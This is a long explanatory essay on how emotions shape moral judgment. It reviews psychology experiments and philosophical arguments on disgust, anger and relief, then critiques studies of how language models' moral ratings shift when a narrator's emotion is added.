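There is little direct evidence about how an actor's relief affects moral judgment. Van Kleef listed the social effects of relief as an open question in 2017. When van Doorn and Kunst searched for experiments on defendants, they used general terms such as "emotion" and specific ones such as anger, shame, sorrow, calm and indifference, but not relief.

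A good experiment would have to tell every participant that the cyclist lived and vary only the driver's reaction. People blame a driver less if the cyclist lives, whatever the driver feels. Comparing a relieved driver whose victim survived with a distraught one whose victim died would therefore confuse the effect of the emotion with the effect of the harm. Some participants could read that the driver was relieved about the cyclist, some that he was relieved about the lack of witnesses, and some that he felt nothing in particular. If relief about the cyclist made judgments milder and relief about the lack of witnesses made them harsher, the valence version would be wrong.

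The nearest evidence comes from Gromet, Goodwin and Goodman (2016), who found that people consider someone more immoral, and even evil, for taking pleasure in another person's suffering, including suffering that he or she did not cause. This clearly contradicts the valence version, because the person's pleasure made judgments harsher. It fits the appraisal version, because someone who enjoys another person's pain must see it as good.

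Ames and Johar's harm-doers also seemed worse if they smiled than if they grimaced (d = 0.51), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It was no larger than the difference between a grimace and a neutral face, so smiling may have looked little worse than showing no emotion. Participants perhaps read Tina's smile as embarrassment or an attempt to smooth things over, rather than delight at soaking her assistant.

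Unlike this sort of pleasure, relief usually comes from the absence of harm, but the two look similar to an observer. If the driver smiles when a doctor comes out to speak to the cyclist's family, a stranger who doesn't hear what the doctor says could mistake his relief for cruelty.

### When the judge feels good

On the valence version, a judge's unrelated good mood should also make a questionable act seem better. Valdesolo and DeSteno (2006) tested something close to this by showing 79 people either a comedy clip from *Saturday Night Live* or a dull documentary about a Spanish village, then asking them about two well-known dilemmas. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. In the other, someone can save the five by flipping a switch that sends the trolley toward one person instead.

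After the comedy, 10 of 41 people thought pushing the man was appropriate, compared with 3 of 38 after the documentary. The clip made no difference to judgments about the switch. Valdesolo and DeSteno argue that most people feel a strong aversion to pushing someone to his death, and that amusement offsets it. The explanation under affect-as-information theory can be much the same, in that if pushing the man feels less terrible, people conclude that it is less terrible.

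If just one of the ten had answered differently, though, the result would no longer have been statistically significant by a standard test. Participants also got no reminder that the comedy had cheered them up, so the experiment can't show whether a reminder would have led them to discount the feeling. Approving of the push is also not quite the same as being lenient, because someone who approves may simply care more about the other five.

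Strohminger, Lewis and Meyer (2011) doubted that good feelings in general were responsible. They compared two pleasant emotions, mirth (the amusement that comedy produces) and elevation, which *Moral Emotions* (2025) describes as a response to seeing acts of uncommon goodness. Mirth made people more willing to accept violations of moral rules in dilemmas like the footbridge, while elevation made them less willing. How pleasant people felt had no apparent effect of its own.

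Like anger and disgust, the pleasant emotions of mirth and elevation push judgments about such dilemmas in opposite directions. Mirth may encourage people to take rules less seriously, while elevation reminds them of what good people do. Relief is also pleasant, but it involves neither amusement nor admiration, so we can't predict from either result how the friend would judge the man's story after learning that the parking fine had been canceled.

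## Whether a feeling can be good evidence that an act is wrong

Suppose the friend has discounted the traffic, the parking fine and the restaurant's bins, and still feels indignant about how the man treated his foster parents. The story itself caused this indignation, so on Schwarz's account it gives the friend valid information about their own response. Experiments can show whether people go on to treat such a feeling as evidence about the act, but not whether they are entitled to. Philosophers who think they are entitled to reason roughly as follows:

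1. Emotions respond to features of acts such as harm and unfairness.
2. With experience, a person's emotional responses come to track those features reliably.
3. So if an act makes an experienced person indignant, that person has some reason to believe it is wrong.

The conclusion is modest, since "some reason" means the friend could still be mistaken and other facts could outweigh the feeling. Even so, critics have disputed every step of the argument.

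### Emotions as perceptions of value

Someone who sees a red table can believe that it is red without working it out from anything else. Some philosophers, including Sabine Döring and Christine Tappolet, think emotions are similar. On this perceptual view, fear is an experience of something as dangerous, and indignation is an experience of something as unfair. According to Mitchell's *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience*, most philosophers who think emotions justify beliefs in this way claim only that an emotion gives a prima facie reason, one that counts unless something defeats it. If the friend learned that the foster parents had threatened the man's wife, the indignation might no longer be a reason to think he had treated them unfairly.

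Jesse Prinz (2007) ties morality to emotion more radically. In his view, an act is wrong relative to a person if that person has a lasting disposition to feel emotions such as anger or guilt about acts of that kind. The friend's indignation is then evidence of wrongness because it reveals this disposition, so information about the friend's response is nearly information about the act. A bad smell could still mislead the friend, because the queasiness it causes reveals no lasting attitude toward people who disown their parents. But Prinz's view also implies that someone with no disposition to mind such acts would be equally right to say that the man did nothing wrong. Anyone who thinks one of these two people must be mistaken has to hold that emotions track something other than dispositions to feel them.

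### When the judgment comes first

If being angry at someone already involves judging that he did wrong, citing the anger as evidence uses the judgment to support itself. The philosopher Justin D'Arms raises a related problem for appraisal theory in *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, a conversation with Scarantino (2016). The appraisal theorist Richard Lazarus held that people feel guilty when they think they have committed a moral transgression. Some philosophers think that a moral transgression just is an act that merits guilt. If they are right, Lazarus's explanation is as uninformative as saying that people feel disgust when they find something disgusting.

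Defenders of the perceptual view reply that emotions don't contain judgments. Mitchell points out that people can be afraid of a spider that they sincerely believe is harmless. If their fear included the belief that the spider is dangerous, they would be contradicting themselves. They seem more like someone who knows a stick is straight but still sees it as bent in water.

This shows that the friend could feel indignant without judging that the man did wrong, but it doesn't show that the indignation came first. *The Limits of Appealing to Disgust* (May, 2018) argues that disgust usually follows moral judgment. People who give up meat for moral reasons are more disgusted by it than people who give it up for their health, and apparently not because they were more easily disgusted to begin with. The paper also cites two studies of electrical activity in the brain, which suggest that people judge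 an act before they process the information that would disgust them. Both studies came from one laboratory, so they don't settle the matter.

A vegetarian whose beliefs about animals caused her disgust at meat would be counting the same evidence twice if she took the disgust as further support for those beliefs. The friend should be similarly wary of their indignation if they have disapproved of estranged sons for years. Indignation that surprises the friend is less likely to come from an old opinion, though it could still be mistaken.

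### Whether experience makes feelings reliable

Peter Railton (2014) argues that our feelings come from a sophisticated learning system that forms expectations, registers when things turn out better or worse than expected, and adjusts. This would explain why a teacher with twenty years of experience may sense that a class is about to turn on one of its students before she can say what signs she noticed. Moral intuitions could draw on the same kind of learning. If they do, they would not be irrational just because we can't explain them.

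Long experience doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. Butterfill's lecture notes *Does emotion influence moral judgment or merely motivate morally relevant action?* compare moral judgments with judgments about moving objects. Everyone has watched thousands of things roll and fall, yet people without physics training tend to judge motion by impetus mechanics, an outdated theory in which a moving object carries a force that gradually runs out. Butterfill suggests that feelings may be raw material for the moral views people form over time. If so, those views could be systematically wrong too.

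People may also get worse feedback on their moral feelings than on their intuitions about motion. They can see where a thrown ball lands, but no comparable event shows that the friend was wrong to feel indignant. People do find out whether someone was hurt, or whether a suspected cheat had cheated, so experience could well train them to detect harm and deceit. It is less clear how experience would teach them to weigh the harm to two foster parents against a man's right to leave his family. Social approval can also train the wrong response. Someone who grows up among people outraged by mixed marriages gets plenty of practice at feeling outrage, and approval for it from everyone nearby.

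*Reasons reflection and repugnance* therefore sets a stricter condition: wise people rely on an intuition only if they developed it through reflection as well as training and experience, and keep reflecting on it. A family mediator's indignation might meet this condition if the mediator had followed up earlier cases and changed their mind about some of them. Hearing many family quarrels would not be enough on its own.

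### Brady's objection

Michael Brady denies that even a well-trained emotion can justify a belief the way perception does. It would be odd to ask someone looking at an oak why they see it as a tree, but natural to ask why they are afraid of a dog. In *Emotional Insight* (2016), a summary of his book of the same name, Brady argues that people who feel an emotion also want reasons for it. Fear and anger hold a person's attention, which prompts them to find out whether the bull in the field is dangerous or the remark was insulting.

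Brady does allow emotions a temporary role. According to Monteleone's review of *Emotional Insight*, Brady considers them "proxy" reasons, which stand in for the real ones until a person finds them. Someone frightened by a lion may rely on the fear at first. But once they have noticed its claws and teeth, their fear gives them no further reason to think it dangerous.

Brady is right about the lion, but this doesn't show that the fear was never evidence. A falling barometer is no longer needed once it is raining, yet it was a good reason to expect rain. Suppose that half the family stories the friend hears involve a real wrong, and that the friend feels indignant about 80% of those and 30% of the others. The chance that a story involves a wrong, given that it makes the friend indignant, is

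(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 73%.

The friend's indignation has raised the chance that the man did wrong above 50%, even if it would add nothing once the friend knew exactly what he did and why. If the friend were indignant about 80% of the innocent stories too, the chance would stay at 50%. So a feeling's value as evidence depends as much on how rarely it arises when no one has done wrong as on how often it arises when someone has.

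Mitchell thinks that questions such as "why are you afraid?" are common because it is often unclear what caused an emotion and whether something has distorted it. He argues that the question would be out of place for some emotions. He also answers another of Brady's objections, that emotions would end up justifying themselves. If indignation is a reason to believe that the man was unfair, and his unfairness justifies the indignation, then the indignation seems to support itself. Mitchell's reply relies partly on the idea that what a person experiences in an emotion depends on the world outside their head. The friend's indignation would then be appropriate because of what the man did, which the friend's feeling cannot change.

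In practice, Brady and his opponents would give the friend much the same advice. The indignation is a reason to ask the man more questions, and the answers should gradually replace it.

### Fitting emotions and moral verdicts

An emotion can be fitting, meaning accurate about its object, and still leave open whether anyone did wrong. D'Arms and Jacobson (2000) use the term "moralistic fallacy" for inferring that an emotion is unfitting because it would be wrong to feel it. In one of D'Arms's examples, someone has to clean a young soldier's disfiguring wound. It would be kinder not to feel disgusted, but the wound is still disgusting.

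The wound example also shows that disgust can be fitting when nobody has behaved badly. Envy may also be fitting when a rival wins an award, though the rival has done nothing wrong. Mitchell's version of the perceptual view has the same limit. In his example, disgust at a public execution would be a reason to believe that the execution is disgusting. To conclude that it is wrong, a person needs the further premise that executions disgusting in this way are wrong. The argument for trusting emotions therefore works better for some emotions than for others. Concluding that an act is wrong takes much less further argument from indignation, if indignation presents the act as unfair, than from disgust.

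In *The good fit*, Yao (2023) thinks that D'Arms and Jacobson separate accuracy from morality too sharply. In the Aristotelian tradition, being a good person includes seeing what matters in a situation and caring about it. Yao argues that when an emotion is the right way to feel in this sense, we can therefore sometimes infer that it is accurate. D'Arms and Jacobson had tried to rule out such inferences with the example of a brave soldier who feels no fear in a battle that must not be lost, although the battle is fearsome.

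Even if Yao is right, the friend would need to know whether a good person would feel the same indignation, because a cruel or narrow-minded person may feel just as certain in theirs.

### The authority of disgust

The best-known defense of disgust as a moral guide is *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998), an essay against human cloning first published in 1997. Leon Kass concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. In crucial cases, though, he considers repugnance "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that reason cannot fully put into words. He asks whether anyone can give an adequate argument against incest between a father and a consenting adult daughter, or against eating human flesh. Few people would trust their horror less if they had no such argument. Kass concludes that widespread revulsion is prima facie evidence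 of a violation, and that anyone who wants to dismiss it must show that it is mere timidity or superstition.

Kass's view is less extreme than his critics sometimes suggest. He also gives reasons against cloning, including the medical risks to the child and the burden of growing up as a copy of someone who has already lived. And his claim about evidence resembles what defenders of the perceptual view say about emotions in general.

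Kass's argument is weak because he chooses acts that nearly everyone condemns. That these acts are revolting shows at most that grave wrongs often cause revulsion. To infer a wrong from revulsion, we also need to know how often people are revolted by something innocent. Martha Nussbaum (2004) argues that people have often projected disgust onto groups such as Jews, women and gay men, with terrible results. She thinks disgust expresses a fear of contamination and a refusal to accept that humans are animals who decay and die. If so, it is no guide to whether anyone has been harmed, and she would give it no role in making law.

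Daniel Kelly (2011) reaches a similar conclusion from the evolution of disgust. He argues that disgust originally protected people from poisons and parasites, and later became attached to social norms. A system for avoiding disease should produce many false alarms, because missing a real threat is so harmful. Suppose food poisoning is 50 times as bad as throwing away a meal. Then it is worth throwing the meal away whenever the risk of poisoning exceeds 1 in 50, or 2%. So even if disgust worked perfectly, most of the food it made people reject could be safe. Kelly worries that disgust toward people produces false alarms just as readily, and that it makes it easier to treat them as less than human.

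An emotion's origins don't settle what it responds to today, because its triggers may have changed. Kurth (2021), in *Disgust Can Be Morally Valuable*, defends disgust at hatred, hypocrisy and cheating, and argues that people can learn to control it when it is misplaced. But they first have to decide when it is misplaced, presumably by asking whether the act was cruel or dishonest. Disgust at a swindler may therefore be appropriate but not much help in identifying swindlers.

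Freiman and Lerner argue in *Self Ownership and Disgust* that disgust is too easy to manipulate, and that it regularly leads to moral judgments that any plausible theory would reject. Neither claim depends on how disgust evolved. Failed replications of the disgust experiments have since weakened the first claim. The second is stronger and also counts against Kass, since he would have to explain why repugnance at cloning is more trustworthy than the repugnance many people once felt at interracial marriage.

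Disgust can still be useful indirectly. May imagines an employee spitting in his boss's coffee. A witness's disgust may draw attention to the risk of illness, which is a reason to think the act wrong. Brady thinks emotions serve to direct attention in this way. The witness can then give a reason that someone less easily disgusted would also accept.

### Why anger is easier to check

Nussbaum is more willing to trust anger, because it involves beliefs about harm and responsibility that other people can examine. If the friend is indignant because the man gave no warning before cutting off two people who loved him, the friend can ask whether that is true. The man may have told them five times that he would leave if they brought up children again, in which case the friend's indignation should fade. If it doesn't, something else is probably sustaining it.

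Anger seems to respond to such facts more readily than disgust does, as Russell and Giner-Sorolla's study of mitigating circumstances suggested. Avramova and Inbar add that people give more elaborate reasons for anger than for disgust. *Bodily-Moral Disgust* describes disgust at violations involving the body as an "unreasoned" emotion. It is hard to know what the friend could ask the man to show that disgust at his story is a mistake.

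Facts can't settle everything, though. Two people might agree about every phone call between the man and his foster parents and still disagree about whether the nagging justified cutting them off. Angry people may also be poor at checking their own anger. Monteleone gives the example of a dangerous driver who nearly causes an accident and is furious when somebody honks. The driver shifts the blame by getting angry, and may be ingenious in defending that anger. Anger's advantage may therefore be greatest when somebody calmer checks it.

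### Do irrelevant feelings discredit moral intuitions?

Some philosophers have used the psychology of emotion to cast doubt on many moral intuitions besides those about purity. They argue that if a bad smell can change what people think is wrong, then people's moral beliefs depend partly on things that have nothing to do with morality, and are unreliable to that extent. This is a debunking argument, which tries to undermine a belief by showing that it has the wrong kind of cause.

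Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2006) argues against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. Since emotions can distort moral beliefs, he argues, people need independent confirmation before they are justified in holding them. Joshua Greene (2008) has a narrower target: deontology, the family of theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. He thinks emotional reactions drive the intuitions behind it. Both use a range of evidence but rely especially on the disgust experiments, because disgust at a smell is plainly irrelevant to whether an act is wrong.

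*Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?* (May, 2014) replies that the effects are too limited and small to support these conclusions. Most of the experiments found an effect only in some participants, such as people who were easy to hypnotize, and even then only in a few of the stories. In Wheatley and Haidt's hypnosis study, disgust made a statistically significant difference to two of the six stories in the first experiment and one of the seven in the second.

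That one story was about Dan, a student council representative who picks discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. Disgusted participants gave him an average rating of 14 on a scale from 0 ("not at all morally wrong") to 100 ("extremely morally wrong"), compared with 2.7 for everyone else, though several philosophers had reported that they condemned him. May thinks this shows a change in the severity of the judgment and not in the verdict, and that only a changed verdict would threaten people's beliefs about right and wrong. He compares this with a study in which wrongs received an average rating of 7.54 out of 10 when described in an unexpectedly readable font and 8.70 when the font was unexpectedly difficult to read.

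May's distinction between severity and verdict is less secure than his point about the size of the effect. On a scale where 0 means "not at all morally wrong", a rating of 14 could mean "slightly wrong", and May acknowledges that it is unclear where on such scales a verdict changes. A small shift could also tip a borderline case. If judgments follow a bell curve and half of people would condemn an act, a shift of 0.11 standard deviations, Landy and Goodwin's estimate for disgust, would raise that proportion to about 54%. If 90% would condemn the act anyway, the proportion would rise to about 92%. Disgust would change a few people's minds about hard cases and almost nobody's about easy ones, which is hardly enough to discredit moral intuition as a whole.

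A defender of the debunking argument could cite anger instead of disgust, since anger seemed to have larger effects on blame and punishment. But the experiments on anger were small and old, and the effect may depend on whether an earlier offender escaped punishment, as the case of the valet showed.

Even a large effect would leave a gap in the argument because, as Strohminger (2017) warns in *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, incidental feelings may not work in the same way as integral ones. An experimenter induces disgust before participants know anything about the act, whereas an integral emotion can arise only once they have learned something about it. Incidental emotions also affect many kinds of thinking. If sadness made people worse at a math exam, that would not show that mathematics depends on emotion. The warning applies equally to Prinz,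 who cited the hypnosis study as evidence that emotions are enough to produce a moral judgment.

Irrelevant influences can distort a person's feelings about an act, but this doesn't show that those feelings are unreliable when nothing is distorting them. However, people can't always tell when they have been influenced, so Sinnott-Armstrong's demand for confirmation is reasonable if the friend has just spent an hour in traffic and can't say what was so bad about the man's behavior. The demand has less force if the friend is calm, has asked what happened, and can point out that the man never opened his foster parents' letters.

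## How language models respond to a narrator's emotion

The friend at dinner can question the man until the facts matter more than anyone's feelings, but a language model given only his one sentence can't. A language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. To get a rating from one, researchers write a prompt containing the act, a scale and some instructions, and the model continues the text with a number.

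Saim and Jiang used this method to test whether a narrator's emotion changes models' ratings of how acceptable an act is. The narrator is the person who acted, so the emotion is the actor's rather than the judge's.

### Adding an emotion to a sentence

The man's sentence about his foster parents is in Social-Chem-101, a collection of short descriptions of everyday situations. Each act has an estimate, from 0 to 4, of how widely people agree about it. Saim and Jiang took situations from the Reddit forum where he posted and focused on the 4,678 that scored below 3, which they call contested.

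They also used 1,008 claims about what someone deserves, from a test set called ETHICS. The claims come in groups of four, and those within a group differ by only a few words. In one group, the narrator expects a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is their anniversary, because it is the narrator's birthday, because his brother has died, or because the narrator cheated on him. ETHICS labels the first two claims reasonable and the other two unreasonable.

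OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then wrote two new versions of each item, choosing a positive emotion for one (compassion, gratitude, joy, love, pride or relief) and a negative emotion for the other (anger, disgust, embarrassment, fear, remorse or sadness). It could begin the sentence with "Feeling", "Out of" or "In my" followed by the emotion's name, or use an adverb such as "angrily". It had instructions not to explain the emotion. For example, "completely cutting my teenage daughter from the internet" became "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet."

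Seven models, including GPT-5.1 itself, rated the original and both new versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The shift is a new version's rating minus the original's. The table shows the average shifts for the contested situations, and its last column is the positive shift minus the negative one. Numbers ending in "B" give a model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

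| Model | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 2.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 1.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 0.05 |

Giving the narrator a positive emotion instead of a negative one shifted Qwen-3-8B's ratings by more than two points on a seven-point scale, but barely changed Gemini-3-Flash's. Saim and Jiang conclude that more capable models are less susceptible. Results from the two families with both a small and a large model support this, since the shift fell from 2.36 points to 0.49 in Qwen and from 1.44 to 0.92 in Llama. However, size doesn't reliably predict susceptibility across companies, because the largest Llama shifted more than GPT-OSS-20B.

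Individual ratings moved more than these averages suggest. Negative emotions changed Llama-3.1-8B's rating by three points or more in over a fifth of situations. The shifts were about as large for acts that most people agree about, averaging +1.18 and −0.87 for Llama-3.1-8B and +0.97 and −0.64 for Qwen-3-8B.

Saim and Jiang also calculated how often the ratings agreed with affect-as-information theory, which they take to predict that positive emotions raise acceptability and negative ones lower it (the valence version of the theory). Qwen-3-8B's ratings fully agreed with this prediction in 79% of situations. Gemini-3-Flash's agreed in around 50%, which Saim and Jiang describe as near chance, and GPT-5.1's agreed least often. But 50% is the chance rate only if ratings always change and each emotion counts separately. If both emotions have to move the rating in the predicted direction, chance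 is 25% at most. A model that often leaves its rating unchanged will also score badly on this measure, though ignoring an irrelevant emotion may be right.

### When an unreasonable claim comes out ahead

The claims about deserving things allow a different test, because ETHICS supplies a correct order. Saim and Jiang average a model's ratings for the two reasonable claims in a group, do the same for the two unreasonable ones, and subtract. In their worked example, the averages are at first 5.5 and 3.0. After GPT-5.1 adds a negative emotion to all four claims, they are 4.0 and 4.5. The gap goes from

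5.5 − 3.0 = 2.5

to

4.0 − 4.5 = −0.5.

The gap between the model's acceptability ratings for reasonable and unreasonable claims has shrunk (a "collapse") and changed sign (a "flip"), so the model now rates the unreasonable claims as more acceptable.

Llama-3.1-8B had the highest flip rate, at 20% of groups with negative emotions, but its rate with positive ones was 11%. Qwen-3-8B's rates were 19% and 18%, and GPT-OSS-20B's were 16% and 14%. GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen-3-30B had rates of only 3% or 4%.

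The models only gave ratings from 1 to 7, not the "binary moral judgments" that the abstract says were reversed in 20% of cases. The formula also counts more than reversals. It records a flip whenever the gap's sign differs from its original sign, so a gap that goes from 2.5 to zero counts, even though the result is a tie. It also counts corrections, where a model at first rates the unreasonable claims higher and the emotion happens to put them in the right order. The 1,008 claims make 252 groups, so 20% is about 50 groups, and an unknown number of those were ties or corrections.

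GPT-5.1 also had to use the same pair of emotions for all four claims in a group. This keeps the wording constant, but the meaning of an emotion still depends on the claim. If GPT-5.1 chose remorse for the dinner claims, it would make sense from the narrator who cheated but sound strange from the one with a birthday. A model that treated the two differently would be responding to the content of the claims, so the gap could narrow for a sensible reason.

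### Anger, disgust, remorse and relief

Anger and disgust lowered ratings strongly, as the valence version predicts. For reasonable claims about deserving something, anger reduced Qwen-3-8B's ratings by an average of 1.50 points and Qwen-3-30B's by 2.02. For unreasonable claims, Llama-3.1-8B's ratings fell by 1.08 points with anger and 1.38 with disgust. Saim and Jiang conclude that negative emotions lower ratings of justified claims more than ratings of unjustified ones, but ratings of the reasonable claims probably started higher and so had more room to fall.

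These results seem to contradict the appraisal version, which predicts that an actor's anger will make his act seem less wrong if he is angry at someone who mistreated him. But because GPT-5.1 could not explain the emotions, a sentence such as "Feeling anger, I disowned my foster parents" leaves open whether they provoked him or he simply has a temper. The wording "out of anger" makes it more likely that readers will assume he has a temper.

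Remorse raised ratings of the contested situations, which the valence version cannot explain. It also raised ratings of acts that people agree about, by 1.79 points in Qwen-3-30B and 0.76 in Llama-3.3-70B. But when the narrator made an unreasonable claim about deserving something, remorse made little difference to most models' ratings or lowered them slightly, although it raised GPT-OSS-20B's by 1.70. The man's remorse may make it more acceptable that he cut off his foster parents, but adding "feeling remorse" to "I deserve a raise" hardly strengthens the claim.

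Relief and pride often lowered ratings, even though both are pleasant. In Qwen-3-8B, however, relief must have raised ratings almost as much as the other positive emotions did, because leaving it out changed the model's average shift for positive emotions only from 1.21 to 1.24.

These exceptions also affect how we should interpret the averages for the strongest models. GPT-5.1's average negative shift was −0.24 with remorse included and −0.47 without it. If all six negative emotions were equally common, as Saim and Jiang say, the average shift for remorse alone was

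6 × (−0.24) − 5 × (−0.47) = +0.91.

The same calculation for relief, using averages of 0.12 with it and 0.23 without it, gives −0.43. If GPT-5.1 picked remorse and relief for a quarter of the situations each, the figures would be +0.45 and −0.21. Either way, its averages are small because larger effects partly cancel out. Gemini-3-Flash shows a similar pattern, with remorse at about +0.83 and relief at −0.77 if the emotions were equally common. The two models may respond to emotion but not to whether it is pleasant.

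### Four human raters

To compare the models with people, Saim and Jiang had four annotators rate all three versions of 100 contested situations. The table shows each annotator's average rating of the originals and how far the added emotions shifted it:

| Annotator | Average for originals | Shift with positive emotion | Shift with negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.79 | +0.31 | −0.26 |
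| Second | 3.55 | +0.47 | +0.31 |
| Third | 4.07 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
| Fourth | 3.87 | +0.08 | +0.85 |
| All four | 3.82 | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Only the first annotator followed the valence pattern. The overall average rose from 3.82 to 4.02 with positive emotions and to 4.07 with negative ones, but without the fourth annotator, the average increase for negative emotions is only 0.04.

Remorse raised the ratings of all four. Anger had no consistent effect, with average shifts from −1.1 to +0.6. The effect of sadness ranged from almost none to an increase of about two points. With 100 situations and six negative emotions, each of these averages probably rests on fewer than 20 situations per person. The agreement about remorse is therefore suggestive, and the disagreement about anger could be partly chance.

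Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not share the models' systematic shifts, and they call this an alignment gap, meaning a mismatch between the models and human values. That description is reasonable for Qwen-3-8B but fits Gemini-3-Flash poorly, because the difference in average rating between positive and negative versions was close to zero for both that model (0.05) and the annotators (−0.05). The models' averages also come from 4,678 situations, while the four annotators rated only 100 of them. A fairer comparison would use the same 100 situations for both and many more annotators.

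### A prompt that asks for a change

According to the main text, the models rated each version independently, but the rating prompt in the appendix showed a model the original, the positive version and the negative version together. The prompt included an instruction to rate them independently, but also instructions to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added" and to write a sentence comparing each new version with the original.

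This is a serious flaw, because the wording presupposes that the emotion changes something. A model that gives all three versions a 4 still has to explain a change that didn't happen. Psychologists usually hide their hypothesis from participants for this reason, as Schwarz and Clore did in their telephone study. The prompt alone could have produced some of the shifts, and smaller models might appear more susceptible partly because such hints affect them more. To test this, researchers could show each version in a separate conversation with no mention of emotion.

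Some of the new versions also added a motive along with the feeling. "Out of compassion" gives a person's reason for acting, which is relevant to whether the act was wrong. Someone who reads a friend's diary out of compassion presumably did it to help. Compassion produced the largest increases of any positive emotion, but Saim and Jiang do not separate the "out of" sentences from those that begin with "feeling", so it is unclear how much of compassion's effect comes from the feeling and how much from the good intention.

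Many originals were fragments with no subject, such as the one about the daughter and the internet, while the new versions were complete sentences in the first person. That difference could raise or lower every rating regardless of the emotion, which may be why GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen-3-30B gave slightly higher ratings even with negative emotions. The last column of the first table avoids this problem because it compares two complete sentences.

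GPT-5.1 chose emotions that would be plausible for the narrator and make a strong moral contrast. It may have given remorse to people who had done something regrettable and anger to people in the middle of a fight. If so, comparing remorse with anger also means comparing two kinds of situation. Assigning the emotions at random would have avoided this problem but produced some odd sentences.

### How much could be noise?

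Models can give different answers to the same question because they usually choose each word partly at random. Saim and Jiang kept this randomness low, but they did not report how much ratings vary when the same question is repeated.

Random variation cannot explain the average shifts. GPT-5.1's shifts with positive emotions had a standard deviation of 0.82, so across 4,678 situations, chance would typically move their average by only about 0.82 / √4,678 = 0.012. The observed average was ten times that. Most individual ratings also changed at least a little, but this is weaker evidence because some would have changed even without the emotion.

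Flips are even more vulnerable to noise. Suppose a model gives the two reasonable claims in a group a 5 and a 4, and both unreasonable claims a 4, so the gap between the averages is half a point. If the 5 becomes a 4 on a second attempt, the averages tie, which counts as a flip. Now suppose every repeated rating has a 5% chance of being a point higher and a 5% chance of being a point lower. A group with this half-point gap would flip about 16% of the time with no emotion involved. If a fifth of all groups had gaps that small, noise would flip about 3% of the total, which is close to the rates for GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash. These inputs are invented, but they show that inconsistency alone might explain the lowest flip rates, while a rate of 20% would require a much noisier model.

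Collapses can also occur by chance. If adding an emotion made no systematic difference, the gap would shrink about as often as it grew, so up to half of the groups would collapse. Eleven of the fourteen collapse rates were 50% or lower, and only Gemini-3-Flash's 58% with negative emotions was clearly higher.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 full-length posts from the same forum. They ran each original three times to see how often verdicts changed without any edits. The three verdicts did not all match for about 4% to 13% of posts, depending on the model. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which repetition alone might explain. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%, well above the range for repetition.

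They also found that the models' verdicts depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5% of the verdicts on unedited posts. When they gave the models only the story, without instructions, the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. If prompts have this much influence, a prompt that asks about emotional changes is a poor basis for estimating their size.

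### Narrators who accuse or defend themselves

Some of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's edits resemble expressions of emotion. The researchers added self-doubt, such as "I feel like I messed up here", or wrote that other people thought the narrator had overreacted. These edits moved the models' verdicts toward blaming the narrator. Remorse can still improve acceptability ratings, because judging who was at fault differs from rating the whole episode. A confession can indicate that the narrator was at fault, as remorse does for human judges, and still improve the general rating.

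Across all the posts, self-justification increased verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. The shift was much larger in one post, in which a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models' initial verdicts were that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four verdicts went against him.

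*Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, an earlier study by the same pair, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), had seven models judge 10,826 posts. The models' explanations mentioned people's feelings less often than Reddit users' comments did. Saim and Jiang cite the study as showing that models overlook emotional cues that people use, the opposite of their own finding that models overreact. The evidence is weaker than the citation implies, because the claim about missed emotional context is based on a single post, in which a woman with social anxiety asked her sister to buy emergency contraception for her. The leading Reddit commenter was furious that the sister had chosen such a moment to teach her independence, whereas most of the models weighed support against independence without considering what was at stake.

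The two findings are compatible because a model may fail to infer an emotion that a story only implies but still change its rating when a sentence begins with "Feeling remorse". GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Haiku were also more likely to judge against the narrator when their explanations did mention feelings.

### Newer models as jurors

All seven models in the emotion experiment are older than the strongest ones available in late 2026. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) tested 20 models, including the more recent GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model played twelve jurors with different political views in 500 invented criminal cases. The jurors decided every case with and without a statement of about 15 sentences in which the defendant appealed for sympathy, justified the act, expressed remorse, or combined these. A legal expert had scored the severity of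 each possible verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts stayed the same. When verdicts changed, the statement hurt defendants more than it helped them. Average severity rose in 15 of the 20 models, though never by more than 0.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 became harsher in 13.7% of decisions and milder in 7.9%. GPT-5.5 became harsher in 9.0% and milder in 8.8%, a difference small enough that it could come from inconsistency alone.

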